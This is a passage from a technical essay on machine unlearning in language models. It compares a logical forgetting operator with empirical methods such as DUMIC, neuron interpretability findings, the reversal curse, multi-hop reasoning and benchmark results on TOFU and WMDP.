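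2. **Select.** Another language model checks whether the facts on each path really support the target. DUMIC discards the paths that fail and tests whether the original model knows the remaining facts.
3. **Sever.** It picks a set of facts that includes at least one from every path. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it, and DUMIC chooses the set with the lowest total cost, known as a minimum cut.

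For an example of the last stage, suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's father, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.9 that she is Ginny's mother. One path connects Ron to Ginny through each parent. The minimum cut removes the weaker fact from each path, Arthur's link to Ginny and Molly's link to Ron, with a total confidence of 1.5. But if the model also has confidence 0.95 that Arthur and Molly are married, this cut leaves a path from Ron through Arthur and Molly to Ginny. Cutting the marriage as well would raise the total to 2.45. The minimum cut is now to remove both of Ginny's parent links, with a total of 1.6, so the model would lose the facts about who her parents are.

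The general rule that children of the same parents are siblings is not among these facts, so DUMIC cannot select it for removal. Fg(s) instead keeps every parent fact and breaks the rule for one pair.

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on the Harry Potter books with two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. To check the results, they extracted 4,122 relationships from the text and worked out which supporting paths each model knew. They chose the 100 targets with the most paths and compared three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus DUMIC's cut, and the targets plus every supporting fact the search found.

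Their main score measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong, and otherwise scores the proportion by which its confidence C(P) has fallen. These are the averages over five unlearning methods:

| Model and forget set | Facts to forget | Paths weakened | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
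| Qwen, targets alone | 100 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, targets and cut | 236 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Gemma, targets alone | 100 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, targets and cut | 232 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 639 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

On both models, the cut weakened the paths more than removing the targets alone did, and it did less damage than removing every supporting fact. The averages for Gemma hide some extreme results. With all supporting facts in the forget set, gradient ascent and NPO both scored a perfect 1.000 on weakening the paths, but a model also gets that score if it can no longer answer anything. These models kept none of their neighbouring answers and scored zero on reasoning.

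Removing the targets alone scored 0.76 on Qwen, although the score covers only the supporting facts. An exact Fg(s) would leave those facts untouched and score zero. Some of the targets may have been premises for others, but ordinary unlearning methods evidently also damage related, untargeted facts. When Wang and colleagues instead trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, removing the targets alone scored between −0.64 and 0.11. A negative score means that the model's confidence in the paths rose overall.

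The cut also benefits from containing more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, its average score rose from 0.76 to 0.84, closing a little over half of the gap with the cut. The cut still scored higher with all five methods, but it also lost more neighbouring answers with each one.

The search is the other limitation. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid paths, about half as many as a search of the relationships extracted from the books, and it found none for 7% of the targets. Without the Jacobian lens, it found only 828 valid paths. DUMIC also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen the average score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200.

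### Which true facts should the model lose?

The logic provides a stricter criterion than any of these tests. For an S5 agent, deductive closure makes superficial unlearning impossible. To require deep unlearning, one can simply write

[e](¬Ks ∧ ¬K¬s ∧ K((a ∧ b) → s)),

and it follows that the agent no longer knows both a and b. This covers every chain of reasoning, however long, whereas Wu and colleagues' test covers 48 rules and DUMIC covers the paths that its search happens to find. A language model may not draw every inference open to it, so a tester would have to check the premises as well as the target.

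The condition ¬K¬s also rules out false beliefs, which are different from ignorance. Wang and colleagues' score treats any wrong answer as a broken path, so a model would improve its score by becoming certain that Ginny is somebody else's daughter. Similarly, a model that was sure Ron and Ginny were unrelated could satisfy the threshold because it would have low confidence in the target.

But the logic provides no way to compare the loss of a with the loss of b. Belief contraction uses a ranking to make such choices, but Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory offers little guidance on where to get one.

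DUMIC fills the gap by weighting each fact by the model's confidence in it, which is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much anyone would miss the fact. It might remove an obscure drug interaction before a famous person's birthday because the model is less sure of the interaction. A developer could use other weights in the same calculation, such as how often users ask about a fact or whether it concerns the person who made the request.

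The published measures of damage do not help much with this choice, because they mostly leave out the premises. Wu and colleagues calculate accuracy only on facts outside the chosen minimal set. Wei and colleagues exclude a target's supporting facts when they check its neighbours, as do Wang and colleagues. *GONE* tests retention only on facts that cannot support the target. A method could therefore remove many true and useful premises without scoring worse.

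Whether such a loss is acceptable depends partly on who else has the premises. Anyone can look up Ginny's father. If a user mentions him, a model that has lost only b can again infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings, because it retains a and the rule. Removing a well-known premise therefore makes the model worse without hiding much. The retraining standard would not require removing the premise unless it came from the forget set.

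The case for removal is stronger when a premise is itself private. Suppose Ana wants a model to forget that she is Dr Bell's patient, and the model also contains the facts that she is in his appointment book and that everyone in the book is a patient. The developer should remove the appointment record, because the model needs the general statement to answer questions about other people. Ana would probably have asked for this if she had known about the record. The model can keep the rule that Dr Bell takes only patients from Leeds, since living in Leeds does not make anyone his patient. But if Dr Bell treated everyone on Ana's street, the developer would have to remove either her address, which she may want the model to keep, or a true statement about the practice that other people rely on. The developer should ask Ana before removing her address, and may reasonably refuse to remove the statement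 about the practice.

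## Do a network's weights contain propositions to which the operator could apply?

Deciding which facts about Ana a model should forget presupposes that the model contains facts. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, none of which stands for "Ana is Dr Bell's patient". Fg(p) applies to an agent that either knows p or does not. If nothing in the weights corresponds to p, the operator seems to have nothing to act on, and "the model has forgotten p" only loosely describes a change in the model's answers.

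### The search for stored facts

The objection would be much weaker if researchers could locate each fact in a distinct part of the network. Meng and colleagues (2022) traced facts to particular layers of a language model and changed them by editing those layers. But Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the location of a fact did not predict where an edit would work, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer had stored the fact. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, wrote that they knew of nobody who had identified components of a model that hold its knowledge.

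Recent work looks at smaller parts of the network, individual neurons. A neuron computes a number, its activation, from the text so far, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the model's running state. Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons one at a time because a single neuron often responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

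In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An apparent second job is often an offshoot of the first. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

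*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations increased the Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

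Not everyone accepts the larger conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. For each token (a word or part of a word), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

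Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with one main job is not a stored proposition, because the job is usually to detect or contribute a concept, and a concept is neither true nor false. One of his examples is a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to stories of other voyages. A model can recognise the Titanic as a topic without knowing when the ship sank.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. But a neuron that contributes a single concept can still take part in unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Switching it off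 to remove one fact could damage the other.

It might not remove either of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact uses several neurons and shares them with other facts. The new results make it easier to see how a model produces an answer about Ana, but they do not give a developer a list of statements to delete from.

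### Rules for saying what a model knows

A defender of the operator can reply that a specification describes what an agent knows, not how it stores that knowledge. The clause for K refers only to the worlds that the agent cannot rule out. The computer scientist Allen Newell called this kind of description the knowledge level, a term that appears in the title of Delgrande's account of forgetting. Similarly, the specification for sorting does not cover how a program arranges a list in memory.

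Testing a language model against the specification requires a rule that takes a model and returns the set of statements it knows. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds and let a human interpreter ascribe propositions to a model's outputs, ignoring how the model computes them. This doesn't require the model to understand anything, and they do not think it does. But their interpreter may read one output in several ways, and the result depends on the prompt. Two testers who apply a specification to the same model should get the same answer, so the rule has to fix both the prompts and how the outputs are interpreted.

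The simplest test of whether a model knows a proposition is to have it fill in a blank. A model counts as knowing the capital of Germany if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Fierro and colleagues point out that the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. They turn five philosophical definitions of knowledge into rules for language models, and use three of them to test whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct knows that platypuses are mammals.

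| Basis of the rule | The model knows p if p is true and | Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent belief | it is confident of p and of everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies ¬p | No |
| Justification | it is confident of p and can justify it | Yes |
| Prediction | it is probably right about p and about relevant consequences of p | Yes |
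| Intellectual virtue | it believes p only because it aims at the truth | No settled test |
| Knowledge bank | p is in its store of known statements | No such store identified |

The model generated the statements that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two imply that platypuses are not mammals, which contradicts the first, so the model fails the first rule. It passes the third because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

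The first rule is the closest to epistemic logic because it requires deductive closure and consistency, but it makes forgetting too easy. Llama-3 did not know that platypuses are mammals under this rule, even before anyone tried to make it forget. A developer could make a model "forget" who Ana's doctor is by teaching it one statement that contradicts the fact, while the model still named Dr Bell to anyone who asked. The justification rule has a similar loophole, since a model that names Dr Bell but cannot explain why would not count as knowing the fact, even though it still reveals who Ana's doctor is.

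A loose rule, which requires only one successful wording, has the opposite fault of counting a model as having kept a fact that it gets wrong most of the time. A sensible test would therefore use a loose rule for what the model must lose and a strict one for what it must keep. But K would then have two meanings, and the preservation theorem for Fg(p), which concerns a single K, would not apply without further argument. Fierro and colleagues find that researchers who study fact editing mix rules in this way without acknowledging it. They usually count a model as knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly, but judge the edit by whether it carries over to paraphrases.

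Requiring p to be true causes another problem. The fraud accusations against Dorian are false, so no model ever knew them in this sense, and the developer would have satisfied his request without doing anything. A rule for belief suits this case better. Fierro and colleagues define belief as high confidence in a statement relative to the alternatives. They also describe work by Hase and colleagues, who prefer to speak of a model's beliefs and test whether these stay consistent across paraphrases and implications.

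Kassner and colleagues add a separate component to the model, called a belief bank, which collects the model's answers and looks for the most consistent set. In one version the system uses this set to prompt the model, and in a later version a similar component determines the answer directly. Such a system contains something like a list of propositions, but deleting p from the list would not change the weights, so the deletion resembles putting a filter in front of the model. Any rule based on answers alone can also miss knowledge that is present but not expressed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suspect that most of the unlearning methods they tested leave such knowledge behind.

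There is no general agreement about knowledge that would settle the choice of rule. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and asked whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% answered no and 11% yes; among the computer scientists, 31% answered no and 34% yes. A specification can state its rule and use "know" in that sense without resolving this dispute. The rule belongs in the specification rather than in the details of a test, because it affects whether a developer has done what Ana asked.

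### Networks with an exact reading

For some simple networks, identifying the propositions requires no judgment. Aravanis studies binary networks, whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is rounded to 0 or 1. Each input is an atom, so each combination of input values is a world. The network's beliefs are the statements true in every world for which it outputs 1. The weights can have any values, since this definition depends only on inputs and outputs.

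In one example, Aravanis records four stages in the training of a network that learns to output 1 when at least two of its inputs a, b and c are 1. At first the network outputs 1 for all eight input combinations, so its belief set contains only tautologies. In the next three stages, the belief set comes to include first that at least one of the three atoms is true, then that a or b is true, and finally that at least two of the three are true.

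We can work out exactly what Fg(a) requires of the finished network. It accepts four worlds, the one where all three atoms are true and the three where exactly one is false. Forgetting a adds the counterpart of each in which a has the other value. The network should then output 1 in six worlds, namely all those where b or c is true. If f is the old output and f′ the new one,

f′(a, b, c) = 1 if and only if f(0, b, c) = 1 or f(1, b, c) = 1.

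The network's original beliefs did not include a, so forgetting a removes only connections between a and other propositions, such as "if b is false, a is true". The network keeps "b or c", its strongest belief that doesn't mention a. Anyone can check whether a developer has achieved this by running the network on the eight inputs, without inspecting its weights.

Aravanis also describes training in terms of belief change. Each adjustment of the weights has the same effect as revising the network's beliefs with one sentence and then contracting them by another, where revision means adopting a belief and giving up whatever conflicts with it. For full-meet operations, this is true of any adjustment. For better-behaved operations, Aravanis assumes that the set of worlds on which the network disagrees with its final state only shrinks during training, which often happens but is not guaranteed.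 This does not mean that training already contains a forgetting operator, because Aravanis's proof constructs the two sentences from the network's beliefs after the adjustment, so they can describe the destruction of many beliefs as easily as the careful removal of one.

Two things prevent a direct extension to language models. First, there are far too many possible inputs to run. Aravanis's second example distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in images of only 100 black or white pixels, and even these allow about 10^30 inputs. Second, the beliefs would be about strings of text. Every atom in Aravanis's example concerns the colour of a pixel. A language model read in the same way would have beliefs such as "if the first word is 'Ana', the fourth is not 'Leeds'", and someone would still have to connect these with Ana.

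In *The Logic of Hebbian Learning*, Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2022) use atoms that can stand for features of the outside world, and assign each atom a set of neurons, such as those that represent the colour pink. The network classifies φ as ψ if activating the neurons for φ eventually activates all those for ψ. In their example, a small network is shown an orca, a zebra and a panda, and learns to classify penguins as not flying while still classifying birds as typically flying.

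The network learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together. The same researchers return to this rule in a later paper, Schultz Kisby, Blanco and Moss (2024), *What Do Hebbian Learners Learn?*. There they repeat the strengthening until further repetition makes no difference, and write [φ]ψ for "after the agent learns φ, ψ holds". They prove that reduction axioms, like those for announcements and for Fg(p), describe this kind of learning completely, provided that a complete set of axioms exists for the logic without learning. Two of the axioms, which Schultz Kisby sets out in slides on the work, are:

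- [φ]p ↔ p
- [φ]Kψ ↔ K[φ]ψ

Substituting p for ψ in the second axiom and then applying the first gives [φ]Kp ↔ Kp. So learning can neither give the agent knowledge of p nor take it away, because K depends on which neurons are connected and Hebb's rule changes only how strong the connections are. Hebbian learning therefore cannot carry out Fg(p) for an agent that knows p. It does change what holds under a second operator, T, for what is typically true. A forgetting operation for K would have to change which connections exist. A forgetting operation for T could change their strengths instead, but it would probably do so by weakening some of them, which Hebb's rule never does.

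These networks are much simpler than language models. Each neuron is either on or off, signals travel in only one direction, and every neuron connects to every neuron in all later layers. Schultz Kisby lists backpropagation, the method used to train language models, as a question for future work. Kisby and colleagues also assume that everyone already agrees on the assignment of neurons to atoms, though they call it "a major unresolved empirical issue".

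### Keeping the rest depends on the choice of atoms

Even with a perfect rule for reading knowledge off a model, "keep everything else" would not have a fixed meaning. Suppose again that p means Ana is Dr Bell's patient, q means she lives in Leeds, and the agent knows both. Let r be "p if and only if q", which the agent also knows. One can describe the same four worlds with the atoms p and q, or with p and r. In the second vocabulary, q is the compound statement "p if and only if r".

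| Atoms | Worlds the agent considers after Fg(p) | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | p and q; ¬p and q | q | p and r |
| p and r | p and q; ¬p and ¬q | r | p and q |

In both cases the operator changes p and leaves the other atom alone. If the atoms are p and q, making p false leaves Ana living in Leeds. If they are p and r, it preserves the connection between the two facts, so Ana no longer lives in Leeds once she stops being a patient. The preservation theorem holds in both vocabularies, but it protects q in the first and r in the second. No choice of atoms can protect both when p is made false, because q and r together imply p.

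Nobody would choose r as a basic fact about Ana's doctor and city, but in other cases both vocabularies are natural. Suppose Ana has had two tests for the same infection, and both were positive. One clinic records each result separately. Another records the first result and notes that the repeat test agreed with it. If Ana asks both clinics to forget the first result and keep the rest, the first clinic still knows that the second test was positive, while the second clinic knows only that the tests agreed. Which outcome Ana would prefer depends on why she asked.

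The number of possible readings grows quickly with the number of atoms. Fg(p) pairs each world where p is true with the world where p is false and all other atoms have the same values. The choice of the other atoms matters only because it determines these pairs. With one other atom, there are two worlds of each kind and two ways to pair them, both shown in the table. With n other atoms, there are 2^n worlds of each kind and (2^n)! ways to pair them. Three other atoms therefore allow 8! = 40,320 different operations, each of which makes the agent forget p and keep "the rest" in some vocabulary.

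The neuron results suggest a possible basis for choosing among these vocabularies, since neurons with one main function might show which concepts the network uses. But the choice would vary between models. Cammarata trained versions of an image network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones use coarser concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has a neuron for each. The same request could therefore protect different things in a small model and a large one from the same developer.

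The count also depends on who is counting. Cammarata says his percentages depend on what one views as "one thing", for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one or two. Tigges and colleagues agree that whether a neuron represents a single concept can depend on such choices, so they describe neurons mainly by what they do in the network's computations.

Even an agreed list of concepts would not settle Ana's case. "The second test was positive" and "the two tests agreed" use nearly the same concepts, and a model that can express one can express the other. We might learn from a model's neurons that it distinguishes tests from results, but we could not infer from this which statement about them is basic.

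Experiments on whole facts would be more informative. A developer could apply an unlearning method to the first test result, then ask the model about the second result and whether the two tests agreed. If the model could usually still answer the first question but not the second, the method would be treating the results as separate atoms. This would be evidence about the model and the method together, since a different method might preserve the answer about agreement. It would also show only what the developer can easily keep, which need not be what Ana wants kept.

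The request therefore has to include the vocabulary. Before the model unlearns the first test result, Ana and the developer need to decide whether it should retain the second. They also need to name the statement about the second result in the specification.

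## Which assumptions about the agent fail for a language model?

Even if Ana and the developer agree on the vocabulary and on a rule for deciding what the model knows, the results about Fg(p) describe an idealised agent that draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows and never contradicts itself. The developer needs to know which results stop holding wherever a language model differs from that agent.

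### Drawing every conclusion

Deductive closure supports the strongest result so far. An S5 agent that knows the rule about siblings, but not whether Ron and Ginny are siblings, must have lost one of the facts about their father. Closure also lets the agent use a fact in both directions. If it knows that Ana is Dr Bell's patient and understands the words, it also knows that Dr Bell is Ana's doctor.

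Language models often fail at this second task, which is called the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a certain work, and then asked them who directed it. Many of the facts appeared in both directions during training, so a model could learn that such facts are reversible, but each test fact appeared in only one. Models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, scored close to 0%. Two other methods hide some of the words and train the model to restore them. On the invented celebrities, these methods reached 86% with one model and 45% with another, but accuracy fell to 0% when the training never hid the celebrity's name.

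Even the models that could reverse a fact seemed to store it twice. In one of them, a simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the two directions are probably separate entries, but do not rule out a more complicated connection. If they are right, a developer could train a model to stop listing Ana among Dr Bell's patients and find that it still names Dr Bell when asked about Ana.

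The reversal curse is much weaker for well-documented facts in large models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the preceding passage. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions about encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the problem to word order in the training data and finds that training on both orders largely removes it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a fix that only requires adding some regularising examples to the data. But a private fact may appear in a single letter, in one direction,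 which would make it more like the invented facts than the ones from Wikipedia.

Conclusions that combine two facts also test closure. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained models on fictional facts and found that the models could recall each fact perfectly but combined two of them no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The models succeeded when they could write out their reasoning, or when the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt.

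Newer and larger models do better at multi-step questions without written reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions about real facts this way, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them and 34% of three-step questions. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal test with 24 prompts, puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps and GPT-5.6 Sol's at two or three. To answer one prompt, a model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the chain began further back, at Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

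Model size is part of the explanation. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the ability barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The best of them got about half of the simplest two-step questions right, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared once the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. The kind of fact matters too. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* found that the best models could combine facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. According to research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the right intermediate answer and then fails to use it in its later layers.

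Written reasoning brings a model much closer to deductive closure. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash invented facts and then trained it to reason about them in writing. On syllogisms (dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded, so dogs are warm-blooded), it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. Pure reversals, such as naming a person from a description, remained difficult. The model once managed to name the free-diver "who swam with the mythical Kraken" by recalling one invented celebrity after another and checking each description. A model that cannot list Dr Bell's patients might still find Ana by going through names like this.

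Without closure, a model's ignorance of a conclusion does not show that it has lost any of the premises. A model that fails to say whether Ron and Ginny are siblings may still know who their father is, know the rule, and answer correctly once it reasons aloud. The specification therefore has to state what closure would have implied. For the siblings, it needs the extra condition ¬(Ka ∧ Kb), and a similar one for every other set of premises that yields the target. It also has to list the conclusions the model should keep, because a model that retains the premises may no longer give them.

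### Treating every wording alike

By the clause for K, if two statements are true in the same worlds, an agent knows both or neither, so Fg(p) removes a fact in every wording and language at once.

Before unlearning, wording makes little difference to models on average. Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in two phrasings, one close to the source text and one more natural, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. The tests compared results across all the facts, so they do not rule out cases like the model that answered "Berlin" to one version of a question and "Hamburg" to another.

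Unlearning can create a dependence on wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO to make a small Llama model forget that the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books in English. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of overlap with its wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. By both measures the model had forgotten, but its new answer, "She mainly writes in English," still gave the fact it was meant to forget.

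Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so training that makes one answer less likely makes others more likely. Most of the displaced probability goes to answers that were already likely, and these tend to be paraphrases of the original. With NPO, the effect lasted throughout training, and the answers stayed closer in meaning to the originals than those of a model retrained without the forget set.

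To fix this, they sample the model's most confident answers and add them to the forget set. With the same small model and a tenth of the benchmark's authors to forget, this raised a combined score for forgetting and retention from 0.58 with NPO to 0.61, compared with 0.64 for retraining. The method covers only wordings the model is likely to produce when answering the questions in the forget set, so it does not cover a question in Spanish unless someone includes one.

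For a language model, then, ¬Kp stands for many conditions, one for each way of expressing p. Nobody can list them all, so a tester has to sample them, and passing the test shows only that the model has forgotten p in the wordings the sample represents.

### Contradictions and changes of prompt

The proof that Fg(p) works assumes that the agent's knowledge is consistent, because an agent with contradictory knowledge "knows" every statement, both before and after forgetting. Under a literal reading of the logic, a language model that gave one pair of contradictory answers would know every statement and be unable to forget any of them.

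Models do give such answers, as Llama-3 did about platypuses. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem in 15 models of that time. The models judged true statements correctly 85.7% of the time when asked directly, but 92.1% when the user introduced them with "I know that". When users said they believed something false and then asked whether they believed it, the models answered correctly only 54.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% when the belief was someone else's. Newer models may well do better on these questions.

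Different prompts probably draw on different parts of what such a model has learned, and the contradiction appears only when someone pools the answers. This reading is more sensible than concluding that the model knows everything, but the clause for K assumes that the agent has one state of knowledge at a time and that asking it a question does not change that state.

Calderon and colleagues show that this assumption fails badly. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually reproduces it in at least one of two contexts that resemble its training data, and as known if the model usually answers all four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from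 the least visited Wikipedia pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

If a developer had to show only that a model no longer knows a fact in this strict sense, they could therefore pass the test for at least a quarter of these facts without changing the model. The share would probably be higher for obscure facts, such as who a private person's doctor is.

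Small changes to the prompt also affect a model's answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions, but 60% when the question was followed by a meaningless sequence of numbers from 1 to 300. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, models had more trouble producing the answers to reverse questions than to direct ones, but could recognise both equally easily in a multiple-choice list.

The logic can accommodate this if we treat each prompt as a separate agent. Under prompt c, the model has a relation R_c, and K_cφ means that φ is true in every world that R_c does not rule out. The group version of Fg(p), in which nobody can tell the three versions of the event apart, makes the model ignorant of p under every prompt, and the preservation theorem applies to each prompt separately. Pooling the answers doesn't recover p either, as long as no prompt leads the model to rule out the actual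 world. Pooled knowledge rules out a world only if some prompt does, and no prompt rules out the copy of the actual world in which p is false.

The specification then has to define which prompts count. It cannot include all of them, because a prompt that states who Ana's doctor is, or gives enough hints to infer it, amounts to an announcement of p, after which any agent knows p.

### Degrees of confidence

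In the logic, an agent either knows p or does not, but a language model may give the right answer in five samples out of eight. Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if more than half of its answers are right, and their findings hardly change with other thresholds. But no threshold below 100% makes a graded state behave like K, because an agent defined by possible worlds always knows p ∧ q if it knows p and knows q. Suppose a model counts as knowing whatever it is more than 90% confident of, and it is 92% confident of p and 92% confident of q. Its confidence in p ∧ q may be as low as 84%, so it can count as knowing each fact but not their conjunction.

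A threshold also undermines the definition of forgetting. Suppose one in 400 residents of Leeds is a patient of Dr Bell, and the model's only information about Ana is that she lives there. It should then be 0.25% confident that she is a patient and 99.75% confident that she is not. With a threshold of 90%, it would count as believing that she is not a patient, which violates the condition that the agent must not hold p false. To satisfy the condition, it would need to be at least 10% confident that she is a patient. This is forty times the rate for Leeds residents and would suggest that the model had more information about her. A model that was 89% confident that she is a patient would also satisfy the condition.

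Fg(p) adds worlds where p is false but doesn't assign them probabilities. For an agent with degrees of confidence, a better condition is that its confidence in p return to what it would have in the same claim about a similar person it had no special information about. Multiple-choice benchmarks already work this way. On WMDP, Li and colleagues treat 25% accuracy, the result of guessing among four options, as complete forgetting. Their best method reduced a model's score on the biology questions from 64% to 26%.

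### Knowing what it has forgotten

An agent that undergoes Fg(p) ends up knowing that it does not know whether p. The proof assumes that in every world the agent considers at least one world possible, and that every version of the event causes forgetting, so the agent must never suspect that nothing happened and that it still knows p. The proof does not use the introspection axioms.

A language model has no such awareness of the event, because a developer changes its weights and nothing in the procedure informs the model that it has lost a fact. It can discover the loss only by trying to recall the fact and noticing that it cannot.

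Models are not very good at judging what they can recall. Chaudhry and colleagues found that their model's checks of its own recall were often unreliable, which is one reason it did poorly on reversals. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall on two sets of trivia questions by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points. The gain is small, but it means a model does not make its best attempt by default. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, the strongest models could recall 10–20% of facts only with reasoning, so a model that immediately answered "I don't know" would often have been wrong about what it knew.

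In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tested models on puzzles that require them to work out what they know. In one puzzle, a coach tells ten gymnasts that at least a certain number of them have reached a final, then repeatedly asks who knows their own result. The model plays one gymnast and must answer "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Most of the models in the main analysis did well when every gymnast could see everyone else's result, even in stories written specially for the test. When each gymnast could see only a random selection of the others, accuracy dropped sharply for all of these models. An S5 agent would make no mistakes in either version, because both require only deleting worlds after each announcement.

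None of these experiments measures how often a model admits that it doesn't know a forgotten fact, but they suggest that developers shouldn't assume it will. Developers can still require this by listing K(¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p) as a separate condition and testing whether the model says that it doesn't know or makes something up. The rest of the specification does not depend on this condition. Belardinelli and Zhang's models, which allow agents to be unsure of what they believe, show that dynamic epistemic logic can do without introspection.

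### Changing nothing else

The preservation theorem assumes that the event changes p in some copies of each world and nothing else. Updating a network's weights can change more than the intended answer, because the same weights contribute to many answers. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for forgetting a tenth of the fictional authors in TOFU. Higher scores are better, and the usefulness score combines general performance with fluency.

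| | Forgetting, 1B model | Usefulness, 1B model | Forgetting, 8B model | Usefulness, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Gradient ascent with retained data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Forgetting the model's own confident answers too | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

NPO matched retraining on forgetting in both models but damaged the small one much more. On WMDP, where a model has to lose whole areas of knowledge, scores on a general knowledge test fell from 0.58 to between 0.43 and 0.55, depending on the method. Gradient ascent without retained data can destroy a model. After this training, the small Llama model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always".

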